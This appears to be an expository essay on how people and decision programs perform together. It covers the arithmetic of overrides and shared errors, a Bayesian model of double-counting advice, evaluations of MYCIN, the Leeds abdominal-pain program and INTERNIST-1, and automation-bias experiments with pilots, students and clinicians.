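An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 850 of 1,000 cases. Ten of its 150 errors involve a real broken leg, and the person spots all ten. She also thinks she sees one in a tenth of the other 990 cases, at the same rate whether the formula is right or wrong. Reversing those 99 answers spoils 85 correct ones and corrects 14 by luck. The number of correct answers falls from 850 to 789, even though she caught every real exception. To break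 even, she could see a false exception in no more than about 1.4% of the other cases.

Overriding a program's answers to a yes-or-no question helps only if the program was wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrides. If the program is wrong in 15% of all cases, the person must be good at spotting its errors to achieve this.

### A yes-or-no example

The same reasoning applies when the person and the program both answer every case. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the program 85%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases and both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. They disagree in the remaining 29%, with the person right in 12% of all cases and the program right in 17%.

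When the two answers match, the person has no reason to choose another. When they differ, she picks one. If s is the share of disagreements in which she picks the right answer, then

team accuracy = 68% + s × 29%

The team beats the program's 85% only if the person picks the right answer in more than 17/29, or about 59%, of the cases where exactly one of the two is right. If she always accepted the program's answer, she would score exactly 17/29 and match the program. If she chose by tossing a coin, the team would be right 82.5% of the time, which is better than she does alone but worse than the program. Even perfect choices could not lift the team above 97%, because in 3% of cases neither answer is right.

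In practice, a physician's errors and a program's are unlikely to be independent. Both may rely on the same blurred scan or overlook an unusual form of a disease. Suppose they are wrong together in 10% of cases instead of 3%, while their separate accuracies stay the same. The table compares the two situations.

| | Independent errors | More shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 75% |
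| Only the person right | 12% | 5% |
| Only the program right | 17% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 10% |
| Highest possible team accuracy | 97% | 90% |
| Share of disagreements the person must get right to beat the program | 59% | 67% |

Shared errors lower the maximum accuracy the team can reach, and the person must choose correctly in a larger proportion of disagreements for the team to beat the program. The team also gains less when she does. A person who chooses correctly in 75% of disagreements brings the team to about 90% accuracy in the first situation, nearly five points above the program, but to about 86% in the second, little more than one point above it. Laboratory experiments can measure how well people actually choose.

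Improving the program does not necessarily help the team. Suppose the person's and the program's errors are independent at first, and developers then raise the program's accuracy from 85% to 90% by correcting only errors that the person did not share. The team's highest possible accuracy stays at 97%, because both are still wrong in the same 3% of cases. The program is now right in 17 of every 24 disagreements, so the person has to choose correctly in more than 71% of them for the team to do better than the program alone.

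Agreement between a physician and a program is also weaker evidence that both are right when they share errors. Matching answers are right in 68 of 71 cases (96%) when errors are independent, but in 75 of 85 (88%) when more errors are shared. A physician who wrongly assumes independence will therefore be too confident when the program confirms her opinion.

### Two weak signs of a rare disease

The ceilings in the table apply only if the team has to pick one of two finished answers. A person and a program that combine their evidence can sometimes reach a correct conclusion that neither would have reached alone.

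*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The physician and the program each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. A flag is therefore 70 times as likely for a sick patient as for a well one, so it multiplies the odds of disease by 70. One flag raises the odds from 1:999 to 70:999, a probability of 6.5%. Two independent flags raise them to 4,900:999, a probability of 83.1%.

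If treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is above 50%, neither the physician nor the program alone could justify treating anyone. Together they can identify about half of the sick patients, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

This result holds only if the two flags are independent. If both came from the same feature of the same scan, the second would add no information and the probability would still be 6.5%. A physician who believed it was 83% would treat these patients even though more than nine in ten of them were healthy.

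### When double counting makes advice harmful

Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of this mistake, which they call correlation neglect. A person makes it when she treats the program's advice as independent of her own information, even though the two partly rest on the same evidence.

Suppose patients need 10 mg of a drug on average, and a physician's observations of one patient suggest 16 mg. If the average and the observations deserve equal weight, the best estimate is 13 mg. A program that uses the same observations also gives 16 mg. The physician treats this as a second, independent reading and averages 10, 16 and 16, which gives 14 mg. Her estimate is now too high because she counted the same observations twice.

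When the program has some new information as well, its advice has a benefit and a cost. The model's central equation is

gain from the advice = value of the new information − penalty for misusing it

If the penalty is larger than the value, the person would have done better without the program. A person who combined the information correctly would incur no penalty, so advice could not make her decisions worse on average.

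To calculate the two terms, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of small, independent clues about an unknown quantity. The person sees some of the clues and the program sees others, and each averages what it has. The overlap, λ, is the share of the program's clues that the person already has. The model measures the strength of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let p be the precision of what was known about patients in general, h that of the person's own information and a that of the program's. Write T for p + h + a. The expected squared errors are then

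person alone: 1 / (p + h)

program alone: 1 / (p + a)

person who double counts the program's advice: 1 / T + 2λa / T²

The first part of the last formula is the error that would remain if all the program's clues were new to the person. The second part is the cost of the overlap. Setting the assisted person's error below her unassisted error and simplifying gives the condition for the advice to help:

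a > (2λ − 1)(p + h)

If λ is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so even a weak program helps. If λ is above one half, most of the program's clues repeat what the person knows, and its advice does more good than harm only if the program is strong enough.

The next table applies the formulas with p = h = 1 and an overlap of two thirds. The last column shows the error of a person who correctly accounts for the overlap.

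| Program's precision | Person alone | Program alone | Person who double counts | Person who allows for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | 0.432 |

In the first row, the program's new information could improve the person's result by 0.017 (0.500 − 0.483), but double counting worsens it by 0.024 (0.507 − 0.483). The advice therefore makes her result slightly worse, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. In the second row, the assisted person does better than she would alone, which they call augmentation. She also does better than the program, which makes it complementarity. In the third row, the program is so good that her double counting only makes its answer worse. The best choice is to use the program without her, which they call automation.

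With these values, complementarity lasts only while the program's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11. Lower overlap widens the range and higher overlap narrows it. Once λ exceeds

1/2 + h / (2(p + h))

which is 0.75 here, the range disappears. The person should then work alone until the program becomes more precise than she is, after which the program should work alone.

In this model, a steadily improving program always reaches the point of automation if people keep double counting. This result comes from the mistake rather than the program's strength, because a person who allows for the overlap does better than the program in every row of the last column. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to notice shared evidence and designing screens that separate what is new from what the person already has. They also suggest training the programs to predict what people miss,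 which would make a program more useful to a specialist even if it scored no better on its own.

### What the model assumes

In the model, the person knows exactly how reliable she and the program are, always reads the advice, and errs only in ignoring the overlap. A real physician may also trust the program too much or too little. If she gave it less weight than it deserved, she would double count less, and the two mistakes could partly cancel out.

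Squared error treats a dose that is 3 mg too high and one that is 3 mg too low as equally bad, but one of them may kill the patient. The model's results, including the special role of an overlap of one half, therefore do not apply directly to a choice between treating and not treating, where the threshold depends on the benefit and harm of treatment.

It also treats the person's knowledge as fixed. If a physician who relies on a program loses some of her own skill, as Fitts's group feared pilots would, her precision falls, and a comparison made on the first day would overstate what she contributes later. She might instead learn from repeated cases when the program only echoes her judgement. Amin and colleagues describe such learning as a natural extension of their work.

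They assume that overlap stays roughly constant as programs improve, because a better program uses more of the same available clues. A new kind of sensor would change which clues are available, and a physician who stopped looking at something the program already covered would reduce the overlap. They also leave measuring overlap in real work to future research.

To measure how much better a person and a program could do together, researchers need both sets of judgements on the same cases, along with the right answers. A hospital that knows only that its physicians are right 80% of the time and its program 85% cannot work out the ceiling for the two together, which could be anywhere from 85% to 100%. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg showed in 2025, in a result cited by Amin and colleagues, that without data on how the two sets of predictions vary together, no method of combining them is guaranteed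 to improve on both, except under restrictive conditions. This holds even if each set is calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Deferral, in which the program hands a case to a person who is likely to do better, avoids double counting if the program withholds its answer, but its designers still need to know in which cases the person does better.

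## Programs compared with experts on the same cases

Since the early 1970s, researchers have given programs and physicians the same information about the same patients and scored both sets of answers. The answers are easy to collect but harder to judge, because whether a patient recovers or dies doesn't reliably show whether the chosen drug was right.

### MYCIN's first two evaluations

By 1973 the MYCIN team had run about a hundred cases of bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood) through the program, correcting its rules along the way. The specialists at the weekly meetings were impressed, but the team did not want to rely on praise from its own members. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the team's 1984 book, describes the three formal studies that followed.

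The team chose specialists' approval as its standard, and counted MYCIN as correct when it agreed with the specialists, even if both later turned out to be wrong. It decided against using the organism that the laboratory eventually found, because if a program covers four likely bacteria and the culture grows a fifth that no specialist expected, it is hard to call the advice wrong. The patient's outcome was no better as a standard, for the reason given above.

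Shortliffe carried out the first study of MYCIN for his 1974 dissertation. Five infectious-disease physicians at Stanford reviewed 15 cases. Each ran one case on the program and read printouts of the other 14. They approved just under 75% of the advice, which seemed low for a program meant to be expert, but nobody knew what a good human consultant would have scored. The physicians complained that a list of questions and answers gave them no feel for the patient. They also seemed to judge the program more strictly than they would have judged a colleague. Critics objected that all five worked where the program had been built, since prescribing habits and bacterial resistance differ between regions.

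For the second study, in the mid-1970s, the team recruited ten evaluators, five of them from other centres, and paid each a small fee. They read copies of 15 patients' charts instead of printouts. Some took more than a year to return the forms. The evaluators still knew that the advice came from a computer, and one objected that it could not tell how sick a patient was without seeing him. The team had improved the rules since the first study, but approval was again about 75%.

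The abstract of the second study gives a figure of 90.9%, which cannot measure the same thing as the 75%. No whole number of cases out of 15 or ratings out of 150 comes to 90.9%, but 10 out of 11 does. The higher figure therefore probably covers only some of the cases, or one of the narrower questions on the form, while 75% was the team's summary of overall approval. The team took the lower figure as its result and was discouraged by it.

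The MYCIN team had wanted specialists to approve the program's advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on a ward. The team then began to suspect that specialists disagreed too much for any adviser to score that high. To test this, it had to have human prescribers rated in the same way and hide from the raters which prescriptions came from the program.

### The blinded study

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the third study, which dealt with meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN handled the disease picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The team wrote a summary of each case up to the start of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries alone. Five faculty specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident (a physician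 in training) and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. They could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. With MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. Each specialist wrote down their own choice of treatment for each case and rated each prescription as equivalent to that choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and nobody told the specialists that one prescriber was a program.

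| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
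| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. Yu and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good (F = 3.29, p < 0.01). Because the ten included a student who scored 30%, that result does not show that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the test compared 80 totals, one for each pairing of a prescriber with an evaluator, so it allowed for chance in the choice of evaluators but not in the choice of cases.

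Each case's eight ratings made up a tenth of a prescriber's score, so replacing one patient could have changed the order at the top. One case of tuberculous meningitis produced five of the seven failures in the last column. The study is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the faculty and much better than the student on hard cases of one disease, but weak evidence that it was the best of the ten prescribers.

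In the three cases where a majority of evaluators did not approve MYCIN's prescription, it had chosen penicillin alone, which would have worked against the organism the laboratory eventually identified. The evaluators who objected mostly wanted two drugs until the result came in. The county hospital's physicians gave two or three drugs in eight cases, although one drug or none would have been enough in six of those. MYCIN's prescriptions and the physicians' both covered every treatable organism, and each satisfied a majority in seven cases. The evaluators disagreed about how much extra drug exposure is worth accepting to guard against an unlikely organism. Laboratory results cannot settle that question because the answer depends on how much weight is given to benefit and harm.

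### How often the evaluators agreed

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, reanalysed the ratings in 1979. On average, two evaluators agreed 59.1% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable. The evaluators accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, or 53.5%. Two people accepting prescriptions at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so these specialists agreed only a little more often than they would have by chance.

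Letsinger looked for an explanation of the evaluators' disagreement that would let him correct the scores. Neither a few awkward cases nor differences in the evaluators' leniency accounted for it. He found signs of rival schools of thought, but they were too slight to explain much. He also found 37 ratings that appeared inconsistent, such as when an evaluator accepted a treatment from one prescriber and rejected the same treatment from another. Some of these probably arose because the evaluators could see the doses, which they had been told to ignore.

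Disagreement this large pushes everyone's score towards the middle and hides real differences in skill. If MYCIN had been clearly better or somewhat worse than the faculty, ten cases rated this way might not have shown it.

The evaluators' own choices could also be scored as prescriptions, using the other evaluators' judgements. On this measure, the evaluators averaged 69.9%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. They had an advantage because they could read the ten prescriptions before writing their own. *The Problem of Evaluation* says that faculty members received "at best a 70-80% rating" in this study, but their best score in the published table is 62.5%. The range fits the evaluators' scores better. No prescriber in the table came near the 90% that the team had once demanded of its program.

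### Abdominal pain at Leeds

Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds chose to work on acute abdominal pain partly because surgeons can often see whether a diagnosis is right. Their program calculated a probability for each of seven diagnoses by applying Bayes' theorem to the recorded frequencies of symptoms in earlier patients. It used no rules written by specialists. One of the seven diagnoses was "non-specific abdominal pain", the label for pain with no apparent cause.

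Researchers followed 304 patients who came into the surgical unit of the General Infirmary at Leeds between January and December 1971. A registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, examined each patient, and the researchers entered the findings into the computer. They kept the computer's result from the clinicians so that it could not influence treatment.

The program's most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242 cases, or 79.6%, and the registrars were right in 77.0%. The senior clinicians had the advantage of often arriving some hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The researchers also counted as errors ten cases that the program could not have got right. Eight patients had conditions that were not on its list, and in two cases the clinicians could not agree on the findings to enter.

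In practice, the program and the senior clinicians differed mainly in diagnosing appendicitis. The program identified 84 of the 85 patients who had it, and the clinicians identified 75. Six of the patients the clinicians missed waited more than eight hours for an operation. The program wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, compared with 27 for the clinicians.

The program relied on what the registrar had felt and heard, so these figures compare two ways of weighing findings, not two ways of examining a patient. The final diagnosis was also not always certain. About half the patients had non-specific pain, and for many of them the only evidence for that diagnosis was that they got better and went home.

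In a follow-up study, the Leeds team replaced the recorded frequencies with clinicians' estimates. Hasman reports in the 1999 commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the program's performance fell significantly. The program still used the same theorem, so much of its advantage must have come from the records. This is a problem for expert systems, whose numbers usually come from specialists. This problem may not have affected MYCIN, because its choice of drugs hardly changed when its certainty factors were rounded.

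Elaborate reasoning did not make up for poor data and added little to good data. *The Relative Accuracy of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs* reports a test of several methods, from statistical to knowledge-based, on 1,270 women with abdominal pain that might have had a gynaecological cause. Neither the knowledge-based programs nor the more complex statistical methods significantly improved on Bayes' theorem with the symptoms treated as independent, an assumption that MYCIN's designers had distrusted. Even when that assumption is false, the method can still rank the correct diagnosis first.

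The Leeds result did not fully carry over to other hospitals. CLRC, a machine-learning group at Royal Holloway, University of London, worked with an Edinburgh hospital to analyse data on 6,387 patients with abdominal pain. A simple Bayesian program was right in 74% of cases, ahead of registrars (65%) and junior doctors (61%) but slightly behind consultants (76%). The program chose among nine diseases, so its task differed somewhat from the one at Leeds. According to Hasman, such a program may also do worse at a new hospital because clinicians in different places understand the same terms differently, and because hospitals that admit different kinds of patients have different proportions of each disease.

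Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, took a much harsher view of the research on abdominal pain, faulting it for poor trial design, selective reporting and statistical naivety. His conclusion that the computer was less accurate than clinicians is plainly wrong for the 1971 patients, but it has held up well as a warning against expecting 91.8% accuracy elsewhere.

### Formulas against clinical judgement

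Psychologists had been making similar comparisons for longer, mostly with much simpler formulas. After Meehl's 1954 book, researchers compared formulas with professionals at predicting, for example, psychiatric diagnoses and success in training. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly 100 of these studies in 1989 and found that the formula was at least as accurate as the professional in almost all of them.

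Their explanation was that a formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, whereas a person's answer varies with tiredness, recent cases and the order in which the facts arrive. A formula fitted to records also weights each fact by how well it predicted outcomes in past cases. Clinicians seldom learn how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to correct the weights they use.

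*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reviewed studies of human health and behaviour. It found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better than clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a preface quoted by Pollock in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the number of studies at 136 and the share that favoured the clinician at no more than 5%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a smaller and narrower review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

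Formulas predict better than professionals on average, and this finding is about as consistent as any in the field. The difference is modest, and in more than half of the studies that Grove and colleagues examined, the formula had no substantial lead. Usually, a formula does as well as a professional and costs much less. A professional may still do better in particular cases by knowing a rare but decisive fact that the formula leaves out, such as that a person has a broken leg.

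It is less clear how far the result extends to expert systems. They are mechanical in that the same facts always lead to the same advice, so they share the benefit of consistency. But most of the formulas in these reviews took their weights from data. An expert system with weights supplied by specialists is closer to the second Leeds program, which did worse.

### Difficult cases from a medical journal

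*The New England Journal of Medicine* prints case records from the Massachusetts General Hospital in which an invited physician reasons through a difficult case before a pathologist gives the diagnosis. Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 cases from 1969, a year they had not used while building the program. The cases contained 43 major diagnoses. They compared the program's conclusions with those of the hospital's clinicians and the invited discussants.

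| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Invited discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and stated as definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct and first on an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Named a disease the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 58% of the diagnoses, the clinicians 65% and the discussants 81%. The clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11 of the 18 diagnoses that the program missed. In four of the five instances where the program firmly stated a wrong diagnosis, the discussant had also made a wrong one. The program's agreement with a physician was therefore only weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

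INTERNIST-1's most common error, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Low potassium in the blood can contribute to hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain in liver disease. In one case the program diagnosed the encephalopathy and attributed the low potassium to it, so it did not search for the actual cause of the low potassium. The program's disease profiles listed causes and effects together without distinguishing them.

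The test was easier for the program than hospital use would have been. Miller and colleagues looked at 42 cases and dropped 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one of the major diseases involved. They estimated that it covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a patient has three major diagnoses, the chance that all are in the knowledge base is at most 0.75³, or 42%. The program therefore could not have been fully right on most such cases, however good its reasoning. The Leeds researchers had counted patients with diseases their program did not cover as failures.

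By 1994, companies were selling diagnostic programs. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR, which grew out of INTERNIST-1. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases from real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' lists. Kassirer (1994), in *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, an editorial in the same issue, gave the programs a grade of C.

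Berner and colleagues found that each program added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but accepted as relevant once they saw them. This result, perhaps more useful than the accuracy figures, suggests that programs and experts may complement each other. However, the programs produced long lists, and only 19% to 37% of all the suggestions were relevant. A physician would have had to read and dismiss roughly two to four others for every useful suggestion.

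Language models have since done far better on the journal's cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 of them into an exercise that begins with a short summary. The physician or program must then ask for each further finding and order each test, at a price. One language model has the full record and supplies findings and results on request, and another scores the final diagnosis against the published one. OpenAI's o3 model, run within a program that made it act as a panel of physicians, reached 80% accuracy, and 85.5% in its most accurate setting. Twenty-one practising physicians from the United States and Britain averaged 20%.

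The physicians were at a disadvantage because they could not consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines, whereas Stanford's prescribers in 1979 could use any reference. Generalists also faced cases that the journal publishes because they are unusual, and that a hospital would normally refer to specialists. Even so, the lack of textbooks seems unlikely to account for a fourfold difference. The published cases may also have been in a model's training text, so the team kept the 56 most recent ones separate.

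The exercise also avoided two limits of the older programs. INTERNIST-1 could name only the diseases in its knowledge base, and its user had to describe the patient in its fixed vocabulary of findings. A language model is not restricted to a fixed list of diseases and can process ordinary prose. It can also select which finding to request next, although in these cases the findings still came from people who had examined the patient.

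### Advice that no physician acted on

The programs' recommendations did not change any patient's treatment in these medical comparisons. The Leeds team deliberately withheld its results. The ten patients in the MYCIN comparison had left the county hospital's care or been treated there before the study began, and the cases used to test INTERNIST-1 were more than a decade old.

The Leeds researchers calculated that surgeons who always followed their program would have performed six unnecessary operations for suspected appendicitis, instead of the twenty or so that took place. But a senior surgeon would have had his own diagnosis to weigh against the program's.

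The published totals allow a rough estimate of how often a clinician who saw the program's answer would have to choose correctly between it and his own to do better than the program alone. The program was wrong in 25 cases and the senior clinicians in 62. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in about five cases, leaving 20 in which only the clinician was right and 57 in which only the program was right. The clinician would have to choose correctly in more than 57 of those 77 cases, or 74%. If they had shared 20 errors, only one of them would have been right in 47 cases, and he would have to choose correctly in more than 42 of them, or 89%. The study does not show whether clinicians could choose that well.

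A doctor who is already confident of a diagnosis might not look at a program's answer. Hasman describes a study of a program that advised emergency department residents on treating fractures. Before consulting it, the residents were more than 90% confident of their diagnosis and treatment plan, although fewer than 60% of their diagnoses were correct. People that confident have little reason to spend time on a second opinion, and a different program, the desktop version of the Leeds system, took about five minutes per patient.

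The MYCIN team knew that it had tested only part of what mattered. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps in developing an expert system, from the first design to general release. The fourth step is a structured test of the program's decisions, and the fifth is a test of whether its intended users accept it. In 1984, the team could name only a few systems that had reached the fourth step, and essentially none that anyone had formally assessed at the fifth.

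## Laboratory experiments on people who receive a program's advice

Laboratory experiments test how people respond to a program's advice, right or wrong, which the comparisons on written cases did not. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person who follows wrong advice makes a commission error. A person who misses a problem because the program did not report it makes an omission error.

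### A flight planner that treated forecasts as certain

Airline crews often change their route in flight to avoid storms. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tried a planning program for this job on 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used one of three versions, with ten pilots per version:

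- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map, and the program calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and the program found the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the program displayed a route of its own as soon as the case opened. The pilot still had the other tools.

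All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. The researchers chose the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the program handled it badly. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge, although a western route was clearly better.

One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose the eastern route, compared with three in the request group and four in the automatic group. Chance could easily produce a difference this large between groups of ten. What the pilots said aloud as they worked is stronger evidence. Nine of the ten in the automatic group had explored more than one direction in detail, so they weren't accepting the suggestion blindly. Several drew the western route, noticed moderate turbulence in its last third, rejected it for that reason alone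 and went back to the program's route, which they had not examined as closely. One of them told the researchers afterwards that he preferred the western route.

The first case suggests why sketching helped. Pilots who drew their own routes had to zoom in and choose each leg, and at one point they could see how close the shorter path came to the storm. Six of the ten in that group stayed farther from it. In each of the other groups, nine of ten took the program's route, which passed closer to the storm, usually after looking at it only on the national map. Both routes were reasonable, but only the pilots who sketched seem to have considered that the forecast might be wrong. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation to help anyone design a better program.

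Sketching also sometimes led pilots to choose worse routes. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went round a storm on the side with headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in the group had never looked at the wind map. In the third case, another pilot sketched a detour that burned 24% more fuel than the western route. Layton and colleagues suggest that the program should display its best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them.

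### Missed events and wrong instructions

The flight planner could lead pilots only into commission errors. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) examined both omission and commission errors, and its abstract states that people without an automated aid "out-performed" people with one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail and gives figures that are more favourable to the aid.

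Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

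Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no message, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. The table shows average numbers of correct responses. The two figures for wrong instructions were calculated from the others by subtraction.

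| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 at which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 at which it was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 at which it was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid added about 11 correct responses at the 88 events where it worked and removed about six at the 12 where it failed. Students with the aid therefore did better overall, and those without it "out-performed" them only at the 12 events where it failed. But if a mistake at one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake at one of the other 88, the students would have been better off without the aid.

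The students thought the aid was fallible. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated about 81% on average. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions.

In a second experiment, 144 students used the aid, either alone or in pairs. Neither working with a partner nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction measurably changed either kind of error. Students told beforehand about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They still missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. A forewarned person can check a wrong instruction but has nothing to check when the aid gives none. Alberdi (2009), who reviewed research on alerting systems, also warns that errors blamed on "over-reliance" have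 several causes, and that training and new procedures do not address all of them.

### Advice before the decision and criticism after it

A critiquing system is one way to keep people from starting with the program's answer. The best evidence on it comes from blood banks. Before some transfusions, a technologist has to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack a donor's red cells. The technologist does this largely by using a grid of test reactions to rule out candidates, and a mistake can lead to a dangerous transfusion.

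In the 1990s, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested two roles for an expert system on 32 certified technologists (*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, reissued online by its journal in 2020). One version completed parts of the analysis when the technologist requested it. The other monitored the technologist's own analysis and commented on likely errors. The technologists made 29% more errors with the version that did part of the analysis for them. This was a pilot study, so the exact figure matters less than the direction of the difference.

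The group then compared the critiquing version with no decision support. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, report a significantly lower rate of misdiagnosis with the critic across four cases (p < 0.000005). Their full account, *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support* (1999), reports that technologists with the critic made no misdiagnoses in the cases its knowledge covered, and did no worse than the unaided group in a case the critic was not equipped to handle. When the critic fails to comment, the technologist still has her own complete analysis, a protection that the flight planner's pilots lacked.

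The critic's comments also have to come early enough. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics* describes a study of designers who could call up a program's criticism whenever they liked. They often waited until they thought they had finished, when repairs were no longer practical. AIDA avoided this problem by commenting while the technologists worked.

A person can also decide first and then receive the program's full advice, right or wrong. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf tested this in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (1999), using ILIAD and QMR, two of the commercial diagnostic programs that Berner and colleagues had graded in isolation. At three academic medical centres, 216 medical students, residents and faculty physicians each worked on nine of 36 cases based on real patients. They listed possible diagnoses for each case first without a program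 and then with one.

Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it. Students gained more than residents and faculty, and QMR helped more than ILIAD. Participants considered each case twice, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. The difference between the two programs suggests that rethinking does not explain all of it.

The overall effect of advice on accuracy combines answers that improved with answers that got worse. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt counted the two separately in *Automation bias: Empirical results assessing influencing factors* (2014). They gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios. The doctors answered each one, saw a program's advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer. They changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and a right one to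 a wrong one in 5.2%. The advice did more good than harm, but automation bias occurred even though the doctors had committed to an answer first.

### The average over 106 experiments

Most of these experiments compare people with a program to people without one. Complementarity sets a higher standard, since the pair has to beat the program as well. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone applied this standard in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported scores for people alone, the program alone and the two together. Their measure was

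g = (combined score − score of the better one alone) / standard deviation

with a correction for small samples. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. In other words, the combination usually did somewhat worse than simply using whichever side was better. The same combinations beat people alone by a comfortable margin (g = 0.64), so a study that leaves out the program's own score can present the same result as a success.

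The average combines opposite results. People and the program together did worse than the program alone when the program was better than the people (g = −0.54), but did better than the people alone when the people were better (g = 0.46). Two of the experiments illustrate this, one on spotting fake hotel reviews and the other on identifying birds in photographs.

| | People alone | Program alone | Together |
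|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the participants' errors were independent of the program's, we can work out how often participants must have sided with the right answer when the two disagreed. On the hotel reviews they did so about 60% of the time, and needed 69% to match the program's score. On the bird task they did so about 86% of the time, and needed only 61% to match their own unaided score. People who are good at a task also seem to be better at judging when a program is wrong, so advice is most likely to produce complementarity on tasks that people already do well without it.

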